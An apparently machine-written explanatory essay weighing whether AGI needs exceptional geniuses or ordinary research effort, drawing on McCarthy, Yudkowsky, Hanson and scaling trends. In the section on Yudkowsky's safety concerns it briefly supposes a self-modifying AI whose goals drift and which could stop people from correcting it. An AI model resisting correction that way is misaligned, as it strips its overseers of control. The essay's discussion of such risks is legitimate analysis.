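# Does artificial general intelligence require genius, or is ordinary research effort enough?

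## What the dispute is about and how to state it so that evidence can decide

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do nearly all intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some researchers think building one is so hard that only a few exceptional people can make progress. Others think that many competent researchers and engineers, with enough computing power, can get there through an accumulation of modest improvements. Forecasts of when AGI will arrive depend on who is right, because a rich company can hire engineers and buy computers but can't count on finding a genius.

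The term "AGI" has never had one settled meaning. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, trace it to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud and to Shane Legg, who coined it independently in 2001. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system able to do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that a definition based on human abilities is not really general. Hendrycks and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and scored OpenAI's GPT-5 at 57% by that standard.

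The loosest definitions of AGI leave little to dispute. Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig announced in 2023 that AGI was already here, because language models could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do (Musser, 2026, *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*). In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. The AGI Society pointed out in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) that neither gave a definition or a test. If these claims are right, the talent, labour and hardware that went into the models were enough, and the only remaining dispute is about how it happened.

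The question remains open under a stricter standard. Burnell and colleagues propose comparing a system with a broad sample of adults on ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. They distinguish a system that beats the median person on all ten from one that reaches the 99th percentile on all ten. A system at the median would fall well short of doing "nearly all intellectual work", because that includes the work of research chemists and appeal judges.

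### Neural networks, scaling and algorithmic progress

Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are programs made of many simple connected units arranged in layers. Each connection has a strength, called a weight or parameter. During training, the network works through examples and an algorithm adjusts the weights when the network makes mistakes, so nobody has to write the rules by hand. Most leading models use a design called the transformer, which has an "attention" mechanism for picking out the parts of the input that matter most (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2026). A large language model is a network trained on large amounts of text, at first mostly by predicting the next word. Researchers call a family of methods with a common basic design a paradigm, and the current paradigm is large language models built on the transformer.

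Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such figures, put the largest training run it knew of, Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Scaling means using more training compute, more data and more parameters while keeping the design mostly the same. OpenAI's first three GPT models are a standard example, and *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon* treats them as effectively one architecture at three sizes. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, the training compute of frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or about 10,000-fold in all.

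Algorithmic progress is an improvement in methods or data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that it reduces the compute needed by a factor of two to six each year. Combined with growth in compute, this makes each year's largest training run equivalent to ten to thirty of the previous year's. Much of the dispute is about where these efficiency gains come from, and the estimate doesn't show whether a gain came from one brilliant idea or from a hundred people tuning settings.

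### Four things that "hard" can mean

A problem can be hard because it has a high ability threshold, a level of ability below which a researcher is unlikely to advance it at all. It can also be hard because it takes many person-years of work, no matter who does it, because many ideas are missing, or because it needs equipment that does not exist yet. People easily confuse these kinds of difficulty. For instance, *Why AI may not foom* models each improvement to an AI system with two numbers: how much it multiplies performance, and its "cognitive difficulty or amount of intellectual labor". That keeps the model simple, but a single number for difficulty cannot represent a step that only one person is able to take, even if it takes that person just an afternoon.

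A comment thread under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, contains a good argument for separating threshold from effort. One commenter guessed that it takes more brainpower to make progress on aligning AGI (getting it to keep pursuing the goals its makers intend) than on building it, and called alignment the harder problem. Another shared the guess about brainpower but replied that such thresholds are "only weak evidence about relative problem difficulty" for society as a whole. Newton's mechanics, Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism and Shannon's theory of information probably required more of the individual than helping to invent a decent steam engine or rocket did, but the engines and rockets were harder for society to produce. They took more person-hours and, the commenter suspected, more frustration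 and personal risk. The first commenter accepted the point and guessed that alignment is hard in both ways.

These are guesses, and nobody in the thread counted hours. The total also depends on which hours are included. Newton's theory of gravity drew on decades of other people's astronomical observations, and if those hours count, the gap between gravity and the steam engine narrows. The contrast still seems right for the decisive step. Steam also shows how much work can remain after a first success. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history of technology for clues about AI, notes that the first ship to cross the Atlantic under steam was slower than a fast sailing ship.

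The claim that a problem will take a long time is separate from the claim that it will take a genius. Suppose a problem needs *W* person-years of work, and *N* people who clear its ability threshold are working on it. If the labour divides evenly, the problem takes about *W*/*N* years. A theory that needs 20 person-years and that only five people alive can work on would take four years. A machine that needs 100,000 person-years and has 25,000 able people working on it would also take four. If a government doubled the number of competent staff, the machine would take two years, but the theory would still take four because none of the new staff could work on it. These numbers are invented, and real labour never divides so evenly.

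Each missing idea adds a step. If each idea builds on the one before, the total time is the sum of *W*/*N* over all the steps, and a step that involves little work can still account for most of the total if very few people can do it. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems that more scaling will supposedly not solve: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalization and reliability. Even if the list is right, it doesn't show whether these problems need insights on the scale of a theory of gravity or only ordinary research, and a longer list wouldn't show that either. A research programme can easily contain both the "aha" moments and the "long slow grind" that *35 Thoughts About AGI and 1 About GPT-5* presents as alternatives, with an insight every few years and a lot of routine work in between.

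Neither talent nor labour can directly make up for missing equipment. Someone in 2020 who knew every method in use today could not have trained today's largest models, because the computers had not been built. Money can shorten the wait only so far. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre that draws a gigawatt of power takes about two years to build.

### Four hypotheses

The positions in the dispute can now be put as claims about the steps that remain.

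1. Exceptional people are necessary. At least one remaining step has a threshold that only a handful of living people clear. (Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argued for a view of this kind in 2008.)
2. Ordinary effort suffices. Thousands of competent, trained people clear the threshold of every remaining step, and what is left is labour, with whatever equipment money can buy.
3. The problem is beyond any living researcher. For some step *N* is zero, so human researchers will not finish it however long they try, though AI systems might.
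4. Computing power is the main limit, and ideas follow it. The wait for machines is longer than the work at each step, and once the machines exist many people can find the ideas that make use of them.

Different steps may fall under different hypotheses. Someone can consistently believe that language models took ordinary effort and that ordinary effort will not be enough for whatever comes after them. The second and fourth hypotheses can also both be true, if competent people are plentiful and machines are scarce. Epoch AI calls the story of AI progress "dominated by scale", which fits the fourth, although it leaves open how hard it was to find designs that improve with scale. Bengio and colleagues report that most of AI companies' spending on compute goes to research and development, so a shortage of machines also limits how many experiments researchers can run.

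Two confusions make the first hypothesis look stronger than it is. One is confusing the need for genius with the speed it adds. Imagine a project that takes 10,000 units of work and employs 1,000 researchers, of whom 980 do one unit a year each and twenty do fifty each. The project takes about five years with the twenty and about ten without them. Losing them would be a disaster for their employer, but the project would still get done. Evidence that the best researchers are worth many times the average supports the claim that genius speeds things up. To show that genius is necessary, we would need evidence that the others would never have finished, or would have taken too long to matter in practice.

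The other confusion is between needing a new idea and needing a genius to find it. Steven Byrnes, in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superhuman AI to come from a very different paradigm, "brain-like AGI", rather than from larger language models. A reader could accept this and still think that any of several hundred people might find that paradigm. Some useful ideas have been so simple that many people could probably have thought of them. For example, Bengio and colleagues note that models became much better at adding large numbers once people prompted them to work step by step.

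The hypotheses lead to different expectations about things one can observe:

| | Exceptional people are necessary | Ordinary effort suffices | Beyond any living researcher | Computing power is the main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who makes the advances | The same few people, repeatedly | Many people, most of them only once or twice | Nobody makes the decisive ones; lesser advances continue | Whoever has the largest computers at the time |
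| How often two groups find the same idea | Seldom, and years apart | Often, and within months | Often for lesser ideas, never for the decisive ones | Often, soon after large enough machines appear |
| How fast rivals copy an advance whose details are secret | Slowly, unless they hire its author | Quickly | Quickly, until all of them stall at the same point | As soon as they have similar computers |
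| What adding competent people does | Little | Speeds progress, with diminishing returns | Nothing for the decisive step | Little, unless each has machines to use |
| What adding computers does | Improves existing methods, which then level off short of AGI | Speeds progress through more experiments | Levels off short of AGI, unless AI systems take over the research | Speeds progress most of all |

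The table asks for copies of secret advances because copying a published one is weak evidence. Understanding a great idea is much easier than having it, and students learn calculus every year. Independent discovery by two groups (multiple discovery) counts against the first hypothesis only to the extent that the discoverers were ordinary. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, so a handful of geniuses can duplicate one another's work. Twenty duplicates by unknown people would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis.

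The second and fourth hypotheses are harder to tell apart because they differ mainly in the last two rows, and a clean test would need people and computers to vary separately. When laboratories add both at once, a simple before-and-after comparison cannot show which one caused the progress. The first and third hypotheses look alike until someone takes the decisive step.

### Judging an idea without looking at its success

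A genius-level insight is an idea that only a handful of living people could have found at the time, even if others had had the same training, tools and motive. The definition leaves out the idea's later success. If we called ideas strokes of genius because they changed the field, the first hypothesis would be true by definition. An idea may have large effects because it was hard to find, but also because it arrived when the computers were ready or because a rich company spent a great deal on making it work.

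Hindsight can also make a hard idea look easy. Step-by-step prompting looks obvious now, but so do some deep ideas once a good textbook has explained them. Better evidence includes how many capable people were working on the problem, how long the ingredients had been available, whether anyone else came close, and how soon a second group succeeded independently. If hundreds of well-equipped people had every ingredient for ten years and only one of them saw how to combine them, the threshold of ability was probably high. If three groups published within weeks of each other, six months after the ingredients became available, it was probably not high, even if the first paper became famous.

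## The case that only exceptional researchers can make progress

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named the field of artificial intelligence in the 1950s, reportedly said that it needed 1.7 Einsteins, two Maxwells, five Faradays and about three tenths of the Manhattan Project's budget. The best source for this wording is secondhand. Guillén Torres, in *The True Father of Artificial Intelligence*, dates the remark to 1978 and presents it as a resigned admission near the end of McCarthy's research career. The year and the exact figures may be unreliable.

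McCarthy certainly held the opinion behind the joke. In 1972 he thought that AI needed at least one major stroke of genius, possibly several, and that human-level AI was between five and five hundred years away. He gave the same range in later lecture slides: "Maybe 5 years. Maybe 500 years." In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of John McCarthy* (2007), he said that human-level AI "requires new ideas" and that you can't know when somebody will come up with them.

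The money McCarthy's recipe calls for is now easy to find. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, cost about $2 billion in the 1940s. Three tenths of that is roughly $10 billion today, and several technology companies each spend more than that on data centres in a year. If the recipe was right, the field could now be missing only the exceptional scientists it calls for.

In a May 1973 memo, *The Present Scientific Situation in Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy explained why money alone would not be enough. He wrote that nobody understood intelligence well enough to plan a development programme with a good chance of producing it by a given date. He guessed that the problem was about as hard as designing an animal from scratch in DNA and having it breed true. But he blamed the slow progress mainly on "wrong or inadequate methodological ideas", which kept people who wanted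 to do theory away from the right problems. That complaint is more about direction than talent, and if he was right, one person with a better sense of direction could have put many ordinary researchers to good use.

### Yudkowsky's argument from 2008

Eliezer Yudkowsky made the case about talent more fully in three blog posts that appeared on successive days in September 2008. He was then working on "Friendly AI", his name for AGI that reliably pursues goals that are good for people. The posts are *The Level Above Mine*, Yudkowsky's *Competent Elites* and *Above-Average AI Scientists*. They are personal and full of anecdotes, but the argument comes down to four claims:

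1. Ability comes in grades, and people can't tell apart the grades far above their own.
2. Building AGI takes a higher grade of ability than most of the people attempting it have.
3. The ablest researchers see how hard AGI is and work on something else.
4. The people who remain are therefore mostly those who underrate the problem, and none of them is likely to solve it.

Yudkowsky inferred from two encounters that people have trouble telling apart levels of ability well above their own, perhaps from about one standard deviation up, though he called that figure a "wild guess". In the first, a friend who had borrowed a book on probability theory by the physicist E. T. Jaynes compared Jaynes to "a thousand-year-old vampire". Yudkowsky asked whether he gave the same impression himself, and the friend awkwardly shook his head. In the second, a stranger told Yudkowsky that he was really bright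 and "ought to go to college".

Suppose ability follows a bell curve and people can recognise it only up to about one standard deviation above their own. Someone two standard deviations above average could then recognise people at three, a level that about one person in 740 reaches. Everyone higher would look much the same to them, including people at five standard deviations, who are one in 3.5 million. A well-funded company whose managers are clever but not exceptional might therefore fail to recognise a genius it interviewed.

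*Competent Elites* compares how capable different groups seemed to Yudkowsky when he met them. He once left a mainstream AI conference early because the ordinary researchers there seemed so far below the field's big names. Partners at lesser-known venture capital firms seemed more capable than ordinary scientists, and chief executives and hedge-fund traders more capable still. He admitted that his sample was "extremely biased", since he only went to elite gatherings whose organisers would think of inviting him.

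A worse problem is that Yudkowsky's ranking can place someone near the top who is, in his own opinion, wrong about how to build AI, so a high rank doesn't tell us who will make progress. He put Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who had directed MIT's AI laboratory, at or above the level of the most impressive venture capitalist he had met, and said Brooks just came across as "formidable, somehow". Yet he thought Brooks's approach to AI was dreadful and could not remember any striking idea from the talk he had heard.

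Several readers saw the difficulty. One pointed out that companies choose chief executives partly for their ability to seem clever. Another said that testing whether such people are more productive requires looking at something other than how much they "sparkle". Robin Hanson, an economist who wrote on the same blog, added that Yudkowsky's impressions might match people's reputations only because he was using the same cues as everyone else. Yudkowsky accepted that this had some force, but replied that nobody can fake a good mathematical argument in conversation, and that he wouldn't abandon his judgement until someone offered him a better standard. That's a reasonable defence of his ability to spot good mathematicians, but it doesn't show how good a mathematician has to be to help build AGI.

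Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher who helped found the conferences Yudkowsky was describing, objected to ranking people on a single scale of ability. He wrote that people think in different ways, and that Yudkowsky might be rating most highly the kind of thinking he was best at himself. Someone Yudkowsky dismissed as mediocre could have a strength that he was poorly placed to see and that might matter more for AGI. Goertzel had colleagues to defend, and he offered this only as a "maybe", but it is still a good objection because nobody knew in 2008 which abilities AGI would require.

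Even if research ability comes in several kinds, AGI could still require an exceptional level of it. If AGI took five unrelated talents, each at a level that one person in a hundred reaches, only one person in ten billion would have all five, and there might be nobody alive who could do it alone. A team of five specialists could have all the talents between them, and such specialists would be easy to find. Whether the team would succeed depends on whether its members could divide the work or one person would have to do all the thinking.

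### Who chooses to work on AGI

In *Above-Average AI Scientists*, Yudkowsky describes having lunch at one of the first AGI conferences with a man who ran a funded AGI project at a large corporation, with plenty of computing power and probably a staff. The man turned out to be a creationist. Yudkowsky concluded that someone who was wrong about where natural minds came from couldn't understand thinking well enough to build an artificial one, and that evidently nobody had to pass a test before starting an AGI project.

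The creationist was an extreme case. Most people at these conferences struck Yudkowsky as a level above the average researcher at the mainstream conference, but below leading figures such as McCarthy or Peter Norvig, who had become a director of research at Google. He considered a few people exceptions, including Steve Omohundro.

Commenters replied that brilliant people often believe strange things. One cited Kary Mullis, who won a Nobel Prize for inventing the polymerase chain reaction, a way of copying DNA, and who denied that HIV causes AIDS. Mullis is a closer parallel than the usual examples of devout physicists because his strange belief was about biology, the field he changed. Yudkowsky asked his critics whether a creationist could build a mind from scratch, reliably and alone, and Goertzel said yes.

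Yudkowsky attributed the shortage of top people to a selection effect. In the early days, bright people like McCarthy attempted AGI because nobody knew how hard it was, and McCarthy eventually realised "with regret" that he couldn't do it. By 2008, someone like Norvig knew better than to try and became successful in ordinary AI instead, which left AGI to people who didn't understand the problem.

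This effect could be strong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 researchers have the ability AGI requires and 10,000 others are competent but fall short. If 1% of the first group and 10% of the second decide that AGI is worth attempting, the field will contain one person who could succeed and 1,000 who could not. An observer at its conferences would think the effort was hopeless.

But the field would look just as hopeless if AGI were fairly easy for the other 99. This selection effect can explain why the field had failed so far, but it doesn't show how high the threshold is. The argument needs separate evidence that AGI is beyond ordinary researchers, and the three posts offer little except that people had been trying since the 1950s.

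McCarthy is also a poor example of someone who gave up. Nilsson (2012), in *John McCarthy*, a memoir for the National Academy of Sciences, reports that McCarthy spent most of his AI research at Stanford trying to get machines to reason with common sense by means of logic. He thought many discoveries were still needed, but he didn't switch to something easier, and in 2007 he still believed that the ideas in his 1958 paper on the subject were on the right track. His career runs against the selection effect, in which the ablest people recognise the difficulty and give up.

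McCarthy also underrated the problem, despite his great ability. He told the Computer History Museum that he had organised the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, usually counted as the start of AI as a field, because he thought a lot of smart people working together would make substantial progress in a summer. The workshop brought in Marvin Minsky, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, three of the most important AI researchers of the century. McCarthy called the plan "very much over optimistic", and Nilsson reports him as saying that not much really got done. A summer is a short trial and the computers of the time were weak, but the workshop does show that exceptional people were not enough by themselves, even if they were necessary.

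Researchers also avoided AGI in 2008 because it offered little money or prestige, while mainstream AI offered both. Neither reason applies now that the richest technology companies say AGI is their goal and compete for the best-known people in the field. Norvig himself co-wrote a 2023 article claiming that AGI had already arrived. Yudkowsky had allowed for a breakthrough that would bring "Norvig-class minds" back to the problem. They have come back, so his selection effect describes the AGI field of 2008 but can't explain why the work is still unfinished.

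### What Yudkowsky thought a "mob" could do

Near the end of the same post, Yudkowsky changed what the argument is about by conceding that ordinary AGI researchers, though not dangerous as individuals, could be dangerous as a "mob", because they could learn from each other's partial successes and "accumulate hacks as a community". He pointed out that natural selection had produced human intelligence just by keeping its lucky successes and building on them, and that even an average engineer designs far better than natural selection does. So the mob might produce an AI too, though it would have about as much precise control over the result as evolution had over us.

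This is close to the hypothesis that ordinary effort suffices, since many competent people share what works and eventually build AGI. Yudkowsky gave no date, and he clearly didn't expect any one of the projects he had seen to succeed. But he did not say that AGI would require a genius. He thought exceptional ability was needed mainly to build it safely.

His reason had to do with self-improvement. He complained that nearly everyone in the field was rushing to write code instead of looking for "a sufficiently precise theory to permit stable self-improvement". An AI that rewrites its own program might change its goals by accident, and the risk adds up over many rewrites. If each rewrite had an independent 99% chance of leaving the goals intact, they would have only about a 37% chance of surviving 100 rewrites. Trial and error can get a system to work, but it's a bad way to achieve the reliability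 needed here, especially if a failed system could stop people from correcting it. Developing a theory that guaranteed the goals would survive is much more like the work of Jaynes or Maxwell than that of a product team.

Someone can agree with Yudkowsky that safe AGI depends on such a theory and still expect competent people to build AGI without exceptional help, which he would consider the dangerous outcome. Whether safe AGI does depend on such a theory is a separate dispute.

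Yudkowsky narrowed the claim further in his replies to commenters. One found it odd that he distrusted famous researchers who said human-level AI was a long way off, yet trusted himself to tell from a few minutes' conversation that someone couldn't contribute. He answered that judging people was easier, and that he hadn't said these people couldn't contribute, only that "they couldn't have cracked it". Plenty of people who could never solve a problem alone can still advance it, which puts them above its ability threshold.

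Yudkowsky did think some people weren't intelligent enough to work on Friendly AI. The post opens with a man who was eager to help but who, he thought, "didn't have a hope". The man protested that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would have trouble finding anybody.

### Fifty chemists against one genius

James Miller, an economist, defended the chemist in the comments. He argued that most of the benefits of innovation come from gradual improvements to existing products, and that for such work, fifty people just bright enough for a master's in chemistry were worth far more than one person as intelligent as Yudkowsky. He suspected that AGI would also come from small, continuous improvements to services such as Google's search engine, and that Google could keep making them without a precise theory of self-improvement.

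Carl Shulman, another regular reader, asked whether Miller would be surprised by a fifty-fold difference in productivity between the best mathematicians or programmers and those barely able to attempt the work. He said that even in ordinary corporate software, people differ about tenfold on many tasks. Companies hide the differences by giving each person the work that suits them.

If Shulman's figure is right, Miller's fifty chemists together match the genius, and there are far more than fifty people like them for every genius. Like any finite ratio, the figure measures how much faster the genius works and can't show that the genius is necessary.

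Shulman argued that saying four geniuses with 200 passable assistants will do better than six geniuses is quite different from saying 2,000 passable programmers will do better than the four geniuses and their assistants. Someone else replied that in most fields, over the long term, the four geniuses with 200 passable programmers would do best, followed by the six geniuses alone and then the 2,000 programmers.

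That ranking is impossible if people's contributions simply add up. Suppose one genius is worth *r* passable programmers. Six geniuses beat 2,000 programmers only if 6*r* > 2,000, so *r* must be over 333. Four geniuses with 200 programmers beat six geniuses only if 4*r* + 200 > 6*r*, so *r* must also be under 100, which contradicts the first condition.

The ranking does make sense if there are two kinds of work. Routine work wastes a genius's time, while some other work is too hard for the programmers, so 2,000 of them would get stuck at the same point as one would. This is what the view that exceptional people are necessary amounts to, and it's compatible with assistants being very useful. Another commenter simply asserted that without geniuses to guide them, less intelligent people won't make progress "where new thinking is required". Nobody in the thread gave evidence that building AGI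 involves work that hard.

Miller suggested looking at salaries. Managers sometimes earn fifty times what their employees do, and he wondered whether pure engineers ever did. Other readers answered that pay was a bad measure, because engineers will work for less than they are worth and because work like Einstein's had little short-term commercial value. They were right, but even a perfect measure would only have given a value for *r*.

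### The idea that intelligence rests on a few deep insights

The claim that ordinary researchers can't make progress is easier to believe if intelligence has a simple core. On the simple-core view, a mind works because of a few principles about how its parts fit together and how it learns. Once that architecture is right, the mind can learn everything else for itself. Yudkowsky defended a view like this later in 2008 against Hanson, who thought that a mind's power comes mostly from a great many separate pieces of knowledge and skill.

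If artificial general intelligence requires only a few insights, one person or a small group might find all of them. And if thousands of people have looked for them for decades without success, the insights may be extremely hard to find.

On this view, hardware also matters less. One commenter on the 2008 posts was "pretty sure" that a self-improving AGI with roughly the abilities of a very bright person could have become irresistibly powerful on the computers of 1998, and thought the computers of 1988 would probably have been enough. By comparison, training Grok 4 took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, which would take a computer doing a billion operations a second some 16 billion years. Either the commenter was badly wrong or today's methods use vastly more computation than they need to. The second is possible, but nobody has yet demonstrated a design that would prove it.

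McCarthy's candidate for the deep insight was that an intelligent machine should hold its knowledge as sentences in a logical language and reason from them. He thought researchers should work out what a machine has to know before working out how it searches for answers. Nilsson quotes him as saying that logic was as inevitable for AI as calculus was for physical systems. In 2007 McCarthy said that connectionism, the approach based on neural networks, had attracted "a lot of propaganda" and some money but had failed to deliver human-level intelligence right away.

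Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, and people don't supply most of their knowledge as logical sentences. McCarthy may still be right about what the last steps require. But he was one of the ablest people ever to work on AI, and he spent fifty years looking for the crucial insight outside the approach that produced most of the later progress. Exceptional ability evidently doesn't make someone a reliable judge of which insight is missing.

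The step from "few" to "hard" is also weak because a problem can need few ideas without those ideas being hard to have. Some of McCarthy's own contributions were important and fairly easy to come by. One was the alpha-beta method, which makes a chess program much faster. Once the program finds that a move would let the opponent capture its queen, it drops the move without examining every other reply. McCarthy proposed the method, but Arthur Samuel's draughts program and Newell and Simon's chess program also used some form of it. The computer scientist Donald Knuth later tried to establish who had done what, and according to McCarthy he couldn't. The overlap shows that the idea didn't depend on any one of these people, but they were all exceptional, so it doesn't show that just anyone could have found it.

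McCarthy said that timesharing, which lets several people use one computer at once, was obvious, "or at least it was obvious to me". He said that the general idea takes only a few sentences to explain and that it spread very quickly.

The more people have looked for an idea without finding it, the stronger the evidence that it is hard to find. Suppose each researcher in the right area has the same small chance of finding it each year. If 1,000 people have worked there for ten years without success, or 10,000 researcher-years, we can be about 95% confident that the chance is below 0.03% a year. If just ten people have worked there for those ten years, we can only say that it's below about 3%. If the chance were 3%, 100 people would probably find the idea within a year. McCarthy complained that almost everyone was working on the wrong problems. If he was right, few people had searched where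 it mattered, and the lack of results would be weaker evidence that the ideas are hard to find.

### Thirty person-years of work

In a 2025 essay, Steven Byrnes gave a modern version of the few-insights view. He expects AGI to come from a "brain-like" paradigm, not from larger language models. He argues that the human brain contains a fairly simple core of intelligence, mostly a learning algorithm in the cortex, that nobody has yet figured out. He guesses that once researchers have such a method, it might take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research to go from something that seems irrelevant to superintelligence, meaning an AI far better than people at almost everything. On that estimate, ten people could finish within three years, and outsiders might have almost no warning.

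The number is a guess, and it depends on the brain's algorithm being simple and easy to reproduce in software. Even if it's right, it covers only the final stage of the work and leaves out the years of neuroscience and computer science that come before anyone has a method to improve. Hundreds of people could work on an obscure approach for decades, after which it might need only a few more person-years to become the most powerful technology in the world.

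A small team also doesn't have to be a team of geniuses. Ten people might be enough even if thousands of others could have done the job just as well.

One good reason to link small teams with exceptional people is that some designs are hard to divide. Each part depends on all the others, so one person has to understand the whole design. A team of specialists with five different talents can't replace a person who has all five. If the core of intelligence is like that, the few people who can understand the whole design will matter enormously, and adding competent staff won't help much.

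The researcher who has a deep idea can miss its practical use, as happened with Lisp, the programming language that McCarthy invented for AI. Around 1958 he wrote out a function called eval, which could carry out any Lisp program, as a mathematical exercise to impress mathematicians, but they ignored it. Steve Russell, a programmer on the project, noticed that coding the function in machine language would give him a working interpreter for Lisp. McCarthy understood the design better than anyone and was sceptical, but Russell did it anyway.

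Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, makes a more modest claim than Byrnes. He thinks some of the ideas AGI needs are not yet known. If so, forecasters can't predict when AGI will arrive just by extending the trend in computing power, because no one can predict when the missing ideas will be found. McCarthy gave much the same reason for refusing to choose between five years and five hundred.

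The missing ideas may be too hard for nearly everyone, or the tools for testing them may have only just become available, so that someone quite ordinary will find them next year. Benson-Tilsen's claim is consistent with both possibilities, and it's very hard to tell which is true until the ideas are found.

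## The case that ordinary effort is enough

Three arguments support the view that large numbers of competent people can build AGI. Robin Hanson argued that capability comes from many small pieces of knowledge and technique, so no single insight is decisive. Richard Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, argued that cheaper computing has done more for AI than researchers' insight into particular problems. Others argue that trial and error, through many cheap experiments, can find things that nobody could have worked out in advance. These arguments can fail separately, since an end to falling computing prices would greatly weaken Sutton's but barely affect Hanson's.

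### Hanson's thousands of small insights

In 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated whether a single AI could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. Yudkowsky thought this was likely to happen at some point, and Hanson didn't. Their disagreement depended on how much one insight can contribute. If a handful of insights separates a weak AI from a superhuman one, whoever finds them gets far ahead of everyone else, but if it takes thousands, each person or machine can contribute only a little.

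Hanson thought most tools need a few key insights and also "thousands of small insights", which usually come from a large community of people who build and use them. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013), which collects the original posts, he began with the example of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to make tools that would help his team make better tools. By 1968 the team had shown a thousand computer professionals a working mouse, hypertext, email and video conferencing. Yet the tools never made the team radically productive, even at improving its own tools, and it dispersed after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that even a look at modern software would have helped Engelbart much.

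Engelbart's story is good evidence that exceptional insight isn't enough, but weak evidence that it's unnecessary, because somebody had to think of the mouse and Hanson didn't show that many others could have.

Hanson made the case more generally in *Debating Yudkowsky* (2011), after he and Yudkowsky debated in person that year. He cites research finding that most of the value of innovation comes from many small innovations, and that widely useful ones are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. He adds that older AI researchers tend to see new designs as rearrangements of old ones, and that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to run old methods "more vigorously".

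Even if small innovations provide most of the value, a large one may still be indispensable. Suppose a machine needs 999 ordinary insights and one deep one, and won't work if any is missing. Ordinary people could supply 99.9% of the insights and still not have a working machine. Hanson guessed that insights follow something like a power law, with many small ones and a few large ones, and he called powerful insights into the design of minds "quite rare". That helps the case for ordinary effort only if it means that few such insights exist, rather than that people seldom find them.

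### Yudkowsky's answers

Yudkowsky put the number of insights still missing at "about ten" and thought that only one or two of them might be important. Part of his evidence was the difference between people and chimpanzees. Human brains are only about four times as large, yet people dominate chimpanzees, which can't do science. Yudkowsky inferred that a few changes in the brain's design had made an enormous difference.

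Hanson answered in *Debating Yudkowsky* that people's main advantage was culture, which let them accumulate what others had learned. Language made this knowledge more precise and easier to pass on. He also thought culture brings little benefit until there is enough to support it, so a modest difference between two species could have had huge effects.

Yudkowsky also pointed out that people who are good at one mental task tend to be good at others, which might mean that some people have a better brain design. Hanson suggested more mundane explanations, such as differences in overall brain chemistry, or clever people having children with each other.

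In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) argued against the view that no single agent can contribute more than a tiny fraction of the progress in computer science. He attributed this view to Hanson but noted that Hanson hadn't confirmed it. He again used evolution as his counterexample. Evolution didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so he concluded that large improvements in thinking apparently don't become exponentially harder to make.

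This is a reasonable argument that a few changes can matter a great deal, but it doesn't support the case for genius, because a blind process produced those changes. Finding them within a human lifetime might still take a brilliant mind.

### Whose predictions fared better

*Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a 2023 review, examines the predictions from the debate that later events had tested and concludes that Hanson did slightly better. He had expected AI projects to converge on similar designs, so that an improvement in one would help the others. Most of the field now uses neural networks, very often transformers. Hanson had also put more weight on hardware, whereas Yudkowsky had estimated that a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even 1996, could run a mind about as intelligent as a person's.

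Hanson was wrong about Cyc, a project to give a computer common sense by having people enter facts by hand as logical statements. He thought it was promising, while Yudkowsky gave it almost no chance. Cyc reached about 25 million statements, and language models now far surpass it. Its failure is a problem for Hanson's larger argument because Cyc was a clear example of many people adding many small pieces. It shows that a lot of ordinary effort can go into the wrong kind of piece for decades.

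The evidence on whether AI needs content, meaning knowledge people have already built up, is mixed. In 2017 AlphaGo Zero, a program from Google DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his view that a good design can do without human knowledge. Hanson replied that it was weak evidence, since he had always allowed that narrow tools could make quick progress that way. Language models, which are much more general, learn from a large share of everything people have written. That is closer to what Hanson expected, although nobody had to enter the facts by hand.

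The review also favors Hanson in the argument about many small insights, partly because of how Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, described GPT-4. In a March 2023 interview (Auphonic's *Sam Altman*), he said that OpenAI was good at "finding a lot of small wins and multiplying them together". He said GPT-4 took "hundreds of complicated things", including how the company collected and cleaned the data and ran the training, though from outside it might look like the result of one change. Because such gains multiply, two hundred improvements of 1% each make a system more than seven times as good, even though hardly anyone would notice any one of them.

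One reader of the review disagreed, writing that the transformer's main idea was very simple and that GPT-4 seemed to differ from GPT-3 mainly in using far more computing power, which took a lot of engineering. The first system to reach a new level often contains many clumsy fixes that later versions drop. The reader therefore expected someone to match GPT-4 within two or three years using very simple code, with at most two real insights that GPT-3 had lacked.

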